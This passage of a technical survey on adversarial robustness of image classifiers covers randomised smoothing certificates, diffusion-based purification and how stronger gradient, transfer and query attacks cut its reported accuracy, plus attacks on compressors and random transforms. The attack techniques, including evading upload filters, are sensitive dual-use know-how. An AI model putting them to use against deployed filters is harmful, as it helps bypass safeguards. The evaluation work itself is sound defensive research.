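In the turtle example, a change of length 0.25 could cut the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of length 0.5 could cut it to 63%. The guarantee ends at 0.58, where the share could fall to 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because some classifier with the same probabilities would fail just outside R.

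This argument doesn't work for random resizing. An image has 12,528 possible resized and padded versions. A slightly altered image also has 12,528, and the two sets generally don't overlap, so the network's answers on the first set can't be used to prove anything about its answers on the second.

The theorem also holds for any f, even if the network's gradients are useful for an attack and the attacker knows the weights and σ and has unlimited computing power.

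### The price of a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 new copies, count how often that label appears, and compute a lower bound on p_A. In the turtle example, the label has to appear roughly 99,100 times before the defender can claim that p_A is at least 99%. The guarantee is statistical, because there is a chance of at most 0.1% that the bound is too high and the certified radius too large.

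The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, the procedure cannot certify a radius of 1.0, however robust the classifier is. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, certifying one image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can use a change slightly shorter than R to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often gives no answer.

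Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, certified accuracy cannot overstate robust accuracy, except for a small chance of sampling error. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images and reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1.0. On unattacked images, the system for the smaller radius was 67% accurate and the system for the larger radius was 57% accurate.

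These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could alter a thousand of an image's 150,528 values by about 8 brightness levels each, or all of them by about two-thirds of a level each.

### Removing the defender's own noise

Smoothing needs a network that can recognise very noisy images, and most networks can't. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a second network trained to remove Gaussian noise, in front of it. At a radius of 0.5, smoothing an ordinary ImageNet network certified only 4% of images. Adding the denoiser raised this to 33%, or to 31% when the denoiser was trained without access to the classifier's internals. Retraining the whole classifier on noisy images certified more, at 52%. But customers who can only query a company's classifier can't retrain it, and the method also worked on commercial services from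 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Salman and colleagues' denoiser looks like the purifiers of 2018, but it only has to remove the noise the defender added, not the attacker's changes. The theorem treats the denoiser and classifier together as f, so the certificate holds even if the attacker's changes pass through the denoiser intact. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

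Better denoisers therefore give larger certified radii directly, and diffusion models turned out to be very good denoisers. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, and it learns to do this by practising on images with many different amounts of noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a publicly available diffusion model with a publicly available classifier and trained neither of them further. During training, a diffusion model shrinks each image by a factor √α and adds noise with variance 1 − α, where α depends on the step. To match the noise that smoothing uses, the defender finds the step where

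σ² = (1 − α)/α

then scales the noisy image by √α and runs the model once. This certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

Running the diffusion model once worked better than running its usual sequence of many small steps. The full sequence produces sharper pictures, but it adds new noise at each step and fills in details that were not in the original. Training on many noise levels also helped. In a CIFAR-10 test with σ = 0.5, a classifier labelled 72.3% of images correctly after an ordinary diffusion model had cleaned them, but only 60.1% after cleaning by a model trained only on that noise level.

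Some of the improvement came from a stronger classifier trained on extra data. When Carlini and colleagues used a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. The method was also weaker at large radii, probably because a diffusion model given a very noisy image may generate the wrong object. At a radius of 3.0, it certified 13.1% of ImageNet images, while the best specially trained system certified 23.4%.

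### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation that smoothing requires and to avoid using one noise level for every image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate denoiser and classifier with one network that handles noisy images directly. On ImageNet it beat diffusion-based methods at every radius tested, by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, and it cut the computation needed to run the system by a factor of 85. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proved a guarantee for a full multi-step diffusion process, which improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) runs 9 to 12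 times faster than the leading diffusion-based systems but has lower certified accuracy on ImageNet.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. The original theorem requires σ to be constant, but an attacker might change the image slightly so that the system picks a different σ. Sun and colleagues proved, and checked in the proof-checking language Lean, that σ only has to stay constant within the certified radius. They also smooth the network that chooses σ, which gives its choice a certified radius. The system's final radius is the smaller of that radius and the classifier's.

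The main alternative to smoothing uses no noise. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network whose internal features cannot change by more than the image does, measured in ℓ2 distance. The winning label's lead over the others then gives a certified radius after a single run, with no sampling and no chance of error. Earlier networks of this type had performed poorly on ImageNet. The best one in their comparison certified 14.2% of images at a radius of 1.0, while a two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4%.

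The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: network trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Salman and colleagues: trained denoiser | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues: diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Sun and colleagues: noise level chosen per image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
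| Hu and colleagues: no noise | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The first three rows use whichever noise level works best at each radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in any of those rows. Sun and colleagues' row describes a single system, which is the purpose of their method. But their reported gains of about 9% to 17% are over an earlier method that also varies the noise. In their own tests, a diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5 certified more images than their method at the first three radii (64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%), though none at 2.0.

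Guarantees have improved a lot since 2019 at small radii, but much more slowly at large ones. The computation required is also still a problem. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certifying a single input typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies.

### Why the limit and the guarantee can both hold

Smoothing trains the network to handle noise and takes a majority vote, the same two steps that removed the protection in Gao and colleagues' example. There, they reproduced the undefended classifier because, as Cohen and colleagues prove, smoothing a linear classifier with two labels leaves it unchanged. The classifier in the example, the sign of x, is linear and was already the best one available, so smoothing could not improve it. Smoothing can still certify it. An input at x = 1.5 is 1.5 from the boundary, and the formula gives a radius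 of exactly 1.5 for any σ.

A neural network's boundary is not flat, and it often passes very close to ordinary images. If the region of wrong answers near an image is thin, an attacker can aim for it but random noise will rarely land there, so the vote goes to the right label. The smoothed classifier's boundary is then further from the image than the original network's. Gao and colleagues show that a random transform adds nothing to a classifier that already ignores it, but they do not show that a network that has learned to ignore noise is as fragile as it was before. Smoothing depends on this invariance, since p_A is the share of draws on which the network gives the same answer, and a higher share means a larger radius.

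In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about their work, Gao and colleagues report no evidence that random preprocessing works against a white-box attacker. They call randomised smoothing "the only exception" because it can certify the robustness of a decision.

Their successful attacks on noise-trained networks do not contradict the theorem either. The attacks could change every value in an image by up to 8 brightness levels, which on CIFAR-10 allows a total ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.95. With σ = 1.0, it could reach 1.74 for some images, and their attack succeeded least often at that noise level.

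The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where changing every value by 8 levels produces a change of length 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, certifying that distance would require σ to be about 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white. Smoothing with Gaussian noise therefore cannot certify large photographs against the budget that most of the attacks on random transforms used, although some images may still resist those attacks.

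Each certificate also covers only one kind of change. Researchers have extended smoothing to other distance measures and to geometric changes such as rotation, but each extension needs its own proof and noise. A Gaussian certificate with a radius of 0.58 does not cover a turtle with a repainted shell, or a picture shifted one pixel sideways if the shift changes the pixel values by more than 0.58 in total. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

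## 2022 to 2026: cleaning images with diffusion models

Certificates from randomised smoothing are slow to compute and cover only small changes. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave up the certificate and used a diffusion model to clean each image once before an ordinary network classified it. Their defence, DiffPure, revived the idea behind PixelDefend with a much better model of what images look like. It reached 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks have since reduced this to between 42% and 47%, and it fell to 16.8% in one test that gave the attacker every random draw.

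### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise:

u = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

Here η has variance 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from u in many small steps, each removing some noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. Generating an image from pure noise typically takes 1,000 such steps, but for CIFAR-10 Nie and colleagues used only the last 100. At the start of those 100 steps, α is about 0.90 and the noise has a typical size of about 40 brightness levels, five times the attacker's usual limit of 8.

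Too little noise leaves the attacker's change intact, while too much hides the object, so the model may draw a different one. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases, but this does not show that the model returns the right picture. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This limit equals the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when the defender does not purify. The case for DiffPure therefore rested on experiments.

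In the main experiment, DiffPure protected a WRN-28-10 network against AutoAttack with EOT, which used 20 draws per step and a budget of 8 levels. The protected network correctly classified 89.0% of clean images and 70.64% of 512 sampled images under attack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design scored 65.2% without extra training data.

DiffPure was also attractive because it did not depend on the type of attack. With a ResNet-50 classifier, it kept 70.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 70.9% against ℓ2 attacks and 55.0% against an attack that slightly bends the image. A network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%.

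### Why the gradient is hard to get

Every reverse step runs a large neural network. Ordinary back-propagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. When Lee and Kim later attacked DiffPure, 40 gigabytes of memory could hold the results of at most 20 steps, but the defence used 100.

BPDA avoids this by treating purification as the identity in the backward pass. This had worked well against PixelDefend, but against DiffPure it left accuracy at 81.40%. PixelDefend could move each colour value by at most 16 levels, whereas DiffPure redraws fine detail across the whole picture. DiffPure also shrinks most small changes but lets a few kinds through. An attacker who uses the identity assumes that all changes pass equally well, and so probably uses most of the allowed perturbation on changes that DiffPure removes.

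Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats the reverse diffusion process as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. This takes very little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, and the errors can make the result differ from the gradient of the program the defender runs.

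Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic version, using the same diffusion model. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence. The result is equally consistent with randomness spoiling the attack's gradients, so it should have raised doubts about the attack.

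### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with direct back-propagation through a shorter diffusion process. This process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so it fits in memory. They then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The gradient is approximate, but the shorter process behaves much like the full one.

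With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, this attack cut DiffPure's accuracy on WRN-28-10 to 46.84%. The same attack with adjoint gradients left it at 74.38%. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 63.60% rather than 46.84%. Sitawarin and colleagues had found a similar weakness in AutoAttack against random transforms.

Lee and Kim also examined a variant of DiffPure that steers the reverse process towards the input image to preserve its content. Under BPDA, this guidance seemed harmless or slightly helpful. Under the new attack, accuracy was 38.4% without guidance, 24.1% when the guidance compared pixel values, and 6.9% when it compared local structure. Guidance made clean images easier to recognise, but when the input was adversarial, it steered the output towards the attacker's image.

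Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed exact gradients through all 100 purification steps by gradient checkpointing, which saves a few intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. Again with 200 attack steps and 20 draws, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83% on the WRN-70-16 classifier. Lee and Kim's similar figure was for a smaller classifier. On WRN-70-16 they had measured 51.13%, so exact gradients lowered accuracy by about five percentage points more than the shortcut did.

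Li and colleagues' attack did not get noticeably stronger with 40 draws per step or with 400 steps. This is some evidence that it had converged, though evaluators of random transforms had drawn wrong conclusions from the same check.

They also found that most of the reverse steps add little robustness. With a sampler that adds no new noise during these steps, accuracy under attack was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one. Using one step saves the defender a lot of time, but it also removes the attacker's memory problem.

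Li and colleagues' own defence, ADBM, trains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, using attacks computed against the classifier that ADBM will protect. The table compares ADBM with DiffPure and a strong adversarially trained network, using WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10. Both purifiers used five reverse steps and were tested with PGD and EOT, while the adversarially trained network was tested with AutoAttack. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to pixel values.

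| Defence | No attack | ℓ∞, 8 levels | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

In these tests, DiffPure does not beat adversarial training against the attacks used in that training, contrary to its original claim. Its claim to handle attacks that nobody trained for holds up, so a defender who cannot predict how an attacker will measure the size of a change to an image still has a reason to prefer purification.

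### Exact gradients and lucky draws

*DiffAttack* (2023) listed three obstacles to attacking diffusion purifiers: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. It reported that DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.88%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that this result was partly due to how the attack counted successes.

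Suppose a random defence misclassifies an image on 5% of draws, whatever the attacker does. An attack that checks the answer at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error will record a success 99.4% of the time. But the defence will probably classify the saved image correctly when run again with fresh noise. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images, purify each one 50 times and average the network's scores. When they ran DiffAttack's code and tested its attacked images this way, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%.

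Their own attack, MEFA, also uses checkpointing. During the forward pass, it moves each intermediate image and the noise drawn at that step out of GPU memory. During the backward pass, it loads these back one step at a time, recomputes the step, and multiplies the step's derivative by the gradient so far. The GPU holds the intermediate values for only one step at a time, so its memory use stays constant however many steps the purification takes. This roughly doubles the running time.

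With 100 steps and 20 draws per step, MEFA reduced DiffPure's accuracy on WRN-28-10 to 41.76%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4 levels, it reduced accuracy to 22%, though this test used only 100 images. The DiffPure paper had reported 40.9%. Li and colleagues had already attacked DiffPure with exact gradients, so MEFA's more distinctive contribution is testing each image with repeated purifications. With one purification per image, three runs of the same attack on the same 60 images gave accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 purifications per image, accuracy ranged from 55% to 58%.

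Averaging also changes the defence. It raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 93%, because it corrects occasional bad draws. It makes the final classification of an image more likely to match the result of most draws, whether that result is right or wrong, which is why it raised accuracy under DiffAttack and slightly lowered it under MEFA.

The largest drop was for an older type of purifier that uses an energy-based model, a network that assigns low values to natural-looking images. The purifier changes the image in 1,500 small steps toward lower values, adding some noise at each step. Its accuracy fell from 54.9% under BPDA to 6.08% under MEFA.

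To get this result, Du and colleagues had to train a smoother version of the model. Each downhill step uses the slope of U, so differentiating the step requires the second derivative of U. The original network was piecewise linear, so this second derivative was zero, and the exact gradient of each step was the same as BPDA's identity stand-in. As with rounding, the derivative was correct but gave the attacker no information about the purifier. The 6.08% strictly applies only to the smoother model, although both versions had scored about 50% under BPDA.

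### What purification does to an image

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that DiffPure moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals on average. This contradicts a natural explanation of DiffPure, that it moves an attacked image back towards the original. The average Euclidean distance to the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, so the typical change to a colour value grew from about 5 brightness levels to about 17. A standard measure of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

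Most of that movement comes from the purifier's own noise. Liu and Wei made many random changes of up to 8 levels to one image and compared two sources of variation in the output. Changing the purifier's random draws produced about 170 times as much variance as changing the input, which is about 13 times as much in terms of distance.

They then fixed the random draws, so that every version of the image received the same noise. The changed images started about 1.00 from their centre and ended 0.24 from their new centre after purification. When the draws varied, the distance grew to 3.28. Each set of draws therefore shrinks the neighbourhood of an image and moves it to a different place.

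This shrinking protects the classifier for the same reason that averaging pairs of pixels protected the four-pixel classifier. A change of 8 levels reaches the network as a change of roughly 2 levels, and some images are far enough from a decision boundary that the smaller change doesn't alter their classification. Liu and Wei tested this explanation by varying the number of noise steps while keeping the random draws fixed and known to the attacker. With 10 steps, changes shrank to 0.55 of their size and accuracy under attack was 0.1%. With 100 steps, changes shrank to 0.23 of their size and accuracy was 23.7%. With 150 steps, they shrank to 0.20 and accuracy was 35.3%.

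Liu and Wei also predicted accuracy without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a change each image needed to fool the bare classifier, then counted the images it would still classify correctly after the purifier shrank the attacker's change. For DiffPure's usual sampler, they predicted 27.8% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For a sampler that skips the initial noise, they predicted 45.3%, and the measured accuracy was 34.9%. The predictions probably came out too high because Liu and Wei measured the shrinking on random changes, while an attacker looks for changes that shrink less.

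Their analysis also indicates which changes those are. Suppose that natural images vary with variance σ² along some direction, and that the purifier takes a step of size h towards more probable images. In the simplest case, where the images follow a normal distribution, the step multiplies a change along that direction by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.5, one step leaves half of the change in a direction in which images hardly vary (σ² = 1) and 99.5% in one in which they vary a lot (σ² = 100). After five steps, 3% and 98% remain. Most adversarial noise lies in directions in which natural images hardly vary, so the purifier removes most of it. Changes that turn one plausible image into another pass through almost intact, like the adversarial digits that a perfect Defense-GAN would leave unchanged.

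Adding more noise would shrink the attacker's changes further, and *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying noise to make diffusion purification more effective. But the classifier also has to recognise the cleaned image. Lee and Kim found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as they added noise, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 200 noising steps.

### What the unknown draws are worth

Liu and Wei split a purifier's measured robustness into two parts:

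measured robustness = robustness with the draws fixed and known + residue from randomness

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 levels, they measured DiffPure's accuracy at 71.9% under PGD with one draw per step, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the attack used the same random draws as the test. They attribute the 23.7% to shrinking and the rest to randomness. Yiming Liu and colleagues, whom they also cite, measured 16.8% with the draws known. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

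| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Random draws at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | Unknown | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | Unknown | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | Unknown | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Unknown, 50 averaged | 41.76% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD on the fixed purifier | Known | 23.7% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues | – | Known | 16.8% |

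Researchers disagree about whether the remaining accuracy counts as protection. The usual white-box attacker does not know the random numbers a defense draws, and Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep them secret. On this view, the attacker in the last two rows is unrealistic unless the system reuses its random numbers or makes them predictable.

Liu and Wei regard the remaining robustness as gradient masking, because the purifier is still easy to fool whenever its random draws are fixed, and the noise only stops the attacker from finding out how. Attacks computed for two different sets of draws pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.08. The cosine similarity between an EOT attack and the best attack for one particular set was 0.17. Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack, since it optimises against the average of many purifiers and is then tested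 on a single one.

In their model of the region around an image, an attack succeeds if its component along the network's weak direction exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is half the attacker's budget, a full-budget attack pointing exactly along the weak direction reaches twice the threshold, but one with a cosine of 0.17 to that direction reaches only about a third of it.

Part of the remaining accuracy is clearly due to a poor search. Liu and Wei's EOT attack left 59.3% accuracy, while longer attacks by other groups left 42% to 47% on similar systems. But a better search might not remove all of it, because the attacker has to choose one image before the system draws its noise. If no single image fools the system on most draws, the attacker will usually fail, even if a different image would have worked for each draw.

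How much randomness helps the defender depends on how often the attacker can try. An image that fools the system on 30% of random draws will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Du and colleagues rightly reject stopping at the first success as a way to measure the average outcome, but it is a fair measure when an attacker can upload the same file repeatedly until a filter accepts it. Randomness helps more when one failed attempt alerts the defender or ends the attack.

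The defender can remove the benefit of retrying by averaging over many purifications, but the computing needed grows in proportion. Du and colleagues' figure of 41.76% is the accuracy of such a system under attack. Its answers hardly vary between runs, so accuracy cannot be staying well above 23.7% just because the attacker doesn't know the draws. The average of many purifiers may really be harder to fool than any one of them, as happens in randomised smoothing. Or 20 draws per step may still give too noisy a gradient, as they did against Sitawarin and colleagues' random transforms until the attack added momentum. No theorem rules out a stronger attack on DiffPure at this budget.

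### Compressors that invent plausible detail

Fixed-randomness tests are a reason to look for purifiers that work without any randomness. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied neural networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. Some are designed only to stay close to the original, and they blur whatever they discard. Others are designed for realism, and they replace lost texture with plausible invented detail, such as new leaves on a tree. All the networks attacked in the paper are deterministic, so attacking them does not require EOT.

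They put CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable level of realism, in front of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran PGD through the compressor and the classifier together on 5,000 images.

| Realism | PGD steps | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 46.1% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| High | 10 | 62.0% | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| Low | 400 | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
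| High | 400 | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

Under the longer attack at 4 levels, greater realism raised accuracy from 7.7% to 19.2%, partly because the more realistic system also classified more clean images correctly. Realism still helped among the images that each system classified correctly without an attack, of which roughly 17% remained correct under attack with low realism and 31% with high realism. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures stay within the range of images the classifier was trained on, and that the invented detail obscures the attacker's changes.

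They argue that masked gradients do not explain the difference, because accuracy falls almost to zero at 16 levels, so the gradients must still be guiding the attack, and because the loss is no more jagged with high realism than with low. These are reasonable checks, but at 4 levels, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 cut the high-realism system's accuracy by nearly half. Its accuracy was still falling slightly between 200 and 400 steps, from 19.9% to 19.2%.

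The true gradient of another compressor, Hyperprior, was no more useful to an attacker than random noise. With either one, PGD left accuracy at 78.8%, the same as with no attack. BPDA cut accuracy to 10.9% when it approximated the compressor with the identity function, and to 1.0% when it used a network trained to imitate the compressor. Learned approximations had given the weakest attack on BaRT, but this one worked better, probably because it had to imitate only one fixed transform instead of ten random ones in a row.

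CRDR's main practical advantage is speed. It processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than an hour for Lee and Kim's improved diffusion defence, so researchers can attack it properly. Räber and colleagues say it is about as robust as diffusion purifiers, but they base this on a ten-step attack. Their 400-step result of 19.2% is close to the 22% measured with MEFA for DiffPure at the same budget. In a small test, Räber and colleagues also reduced Lee and Kim's defence to about 20% using an attack with a budget of 8 levels.

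Neither kind of purifier combines well with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made adversarially trained networks more robust, but their attacks used adjoint gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests, adding diffusion purification lowered one such network's accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, and doubling the number of noise steps lowered it to 53.0%. Räber and colleagues put their realistic compressor in front of eleven leading robust classifiers, and accuracy fell for all of them. These networks were trained to resist small changes to ordinary images, but purification redraws the images before the networks classify them.

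## 2020 to 2026: attackers who do not know the transform or cannot differentiate it

The attacks on diffusion purifiers and neural compressors all used the defence's own code. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter usually sees only its decision, and may not know that the system crops or compresses each picture first. In 2018 the designers of image quilting suggested that this lack of knowledge might make their defence stronger. But the person can still attack a substitute model or query the real system.

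### Attacks on a substitute

A perturbation that fools one network often fools others trained on similar images. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, runs a gradient attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the real system. The attacker never differentiates the real system's transform, so the attack doesn't require the transform to have a useful derivative.

In 2020, *Beware the Black-Box* tested nine defences this way, several built on input transforms. Its weaker attacker trains the substitute on the original labels of the training images. The stronger attacker first sends those images to the defended system and trains on the labels it returns, so the substitute can pick up some of the transform's effects even if the attacker doesn't know a transform exists. The researchers gave this attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images and ran six gradient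 attacks on each substitute. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy each defence gained over an undefended network under the same attack.

On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against the attacker who had all the training images. A modified form of JPEG compression gained 13.8 points against that attacker and roughly nothing against attackers with less data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, the JPEG defence did worse than no defence. A defence based on random resizing and padding gained little on either dataset.

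BaRT, the long random series of transforms, gained at least 12 points on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with all the data. Against attackers with less data, the version with ten transforms usually did worse than no defence, probably because its own transforms caused more errors than a weak attacker could cause in the undefended network. It classified only about 48% of clean images correctly, more than 40 points below the undefended network. On Fashion-MNIST, BaRT with six transforms gained more than 25 points but lost 15 points of clean accuracy.

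The largest gain came from Buffer Zones, which runs up to eight networks, each behind its own fixed, secret transform. Unless all the networks agree, it flags the image as adversarial and returns no label. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, it gained 66.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Withholding labels also gives the attacker's substitute model less to learn from. The study didn't test an attacker who had worked out the secret transforms.

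### Random answers to repeated queries

*Beware the Black-Box* left out attacks that rely only on queries, because earlier work suggested that even slight randomness defeats them. These attacks are either score-based, using the probability of every label, or decision-based, using only the top label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the second type in 2017 with the Boundary Attack. It starts from a heavily altered image that the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only steps that leave it misclassified.

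Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient much as SPSA does:

g = [ L(x + βu) − L(x − βu) ] / 2β · u

Here L is the loss, u is a random direction and β is the size of the nudge. If the system draws a new random transform for each query, the two losses differ partly because of the nudge and partly because the transforms differ. A small β makes this worse, because the nudge then changes the loss very little while the random transforms change it as much as before. A white-box attacker faces the same randomness but gets a slope for every pixel from each backward pass, whereas a query returns only the network's scores.

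In *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested several random defences on ImageNet, mainly on vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them as a list. One of their own defences shuffles the recorded positions of a few per cent of the patches, which has the same effect as rearranging the picture. Others leave out random patches or drop some of the numbers the network uses to compare patches. The table shows results against the Square attack, which changes random square regions and keeps the changes that help the attack.

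| Network | Defence | Correct without attack | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 75.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Small random noise | 75.8% | 36.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Random resizing and padding | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| ViT-small | None | 81.4% | 1.2% |
| ViT-small | Small random noise | 81.4% | 72.0% |
| ViT-small | Random resizing and padding | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| ViT-small | Shuffled patches | 81.4% | 92.6% |

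Random resizing and padding stopped more than three quarters of these attacks while barely reducing clean accuracy, although ordinary PGD had defeated this defense every time in Gao and colleagues' tests. However, the attack had only 100 iterations, which was plenty against the undefended networks but leaves little room for averaging out noise. Gu and colleagues argued that an attacker who averaged over the randomness would still get wrong gradients and would need too many queries, but they didn't test this.

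Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, did test it. Their defence adds random noise to the network's hidden features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They first analysed an attacker who tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss moves the right way. The chance of a wrong decision rises with the ratio

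r = (2ν/μ) · ‖∇ₕL‖² / ‖∇ₓL‖²

where ν is the variance of the defender's noise, μ is the variance of the attacker's trial change, and h stands for the hidden features. If the loss is roughly linear over these small changes, the chance works out at arctan(√r)/π. With r = 100, so that the defender's noise moves the loss ten times as much as the trial change does, the attacker decides wrongly 47% of the time, which is almost guessing. Averaging ten queries at each point divides r by ten and cuts the error rate only to 40%. Averaging a hundred cuts it to 25%. An attacker can also lower r without extra queries by trying larger changes, though a large change is a poorer guide to the slope.

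Adding noise in deeper layers often lets the defender use a higher r for the same loss of clean accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with adding noise to the input, using the Square attack on a ResNet-50 that classified about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Queries per image | Noise on the input | Noise in the features |
|---|---|---|---|
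| No averaging | 1,000 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| Ten answers averaged | 1,000 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Ten answers averaged | 10,000 | 13.3% | 21.1% |

Averaging helped even with the same 1,000 queries, although the attacker could then try only a tenth as many changes. The extra queries alone don't explain the last row. In a separate test with nearly the same settings, 10,000 queries without averaging left accuracy at 48.8% with input noise and 52.8% with feature noise. So Gu and colleagues underestimated averaging, at least for this attack. Averaging did little for NES, a gradient-estimating attack that still left accuracy at about 90% after 10,000 queries, but NES was also much slower than the Square attack against an undefended network.

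The number of queries remains an obstacle for some attackers. Sending ten thousand slightly different versions of one picture may be expensive, and a service that watches for similar queries could notice them.

### Working out the transform first

Most deployed systems crop, resize or compress pictures in the same way each time, for engineering reasons. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that even these steps seriously hinder an attacker who doesn't know about them. In one comparison, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool an ImageNet classifier rose from 3.7 to 28.5 when the system resized or compressed the picture first. Running the attack longer and tuning it carefully didn't eliminate the difference.

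The cause is invariance, meaning that preprocessing turns many different inputs into the same picture. Suppose a system crops each picture from 256 pixels square to 224. The border makes up 23% of the picture, and changes there never reach the network. An attack that spreads its changes evenly therefore needs an ℓ2 change √(256²/224²) = 1.14 times as large as it would without the crop. The table gives the average ℓ2 change that three decision-based attacks needed.

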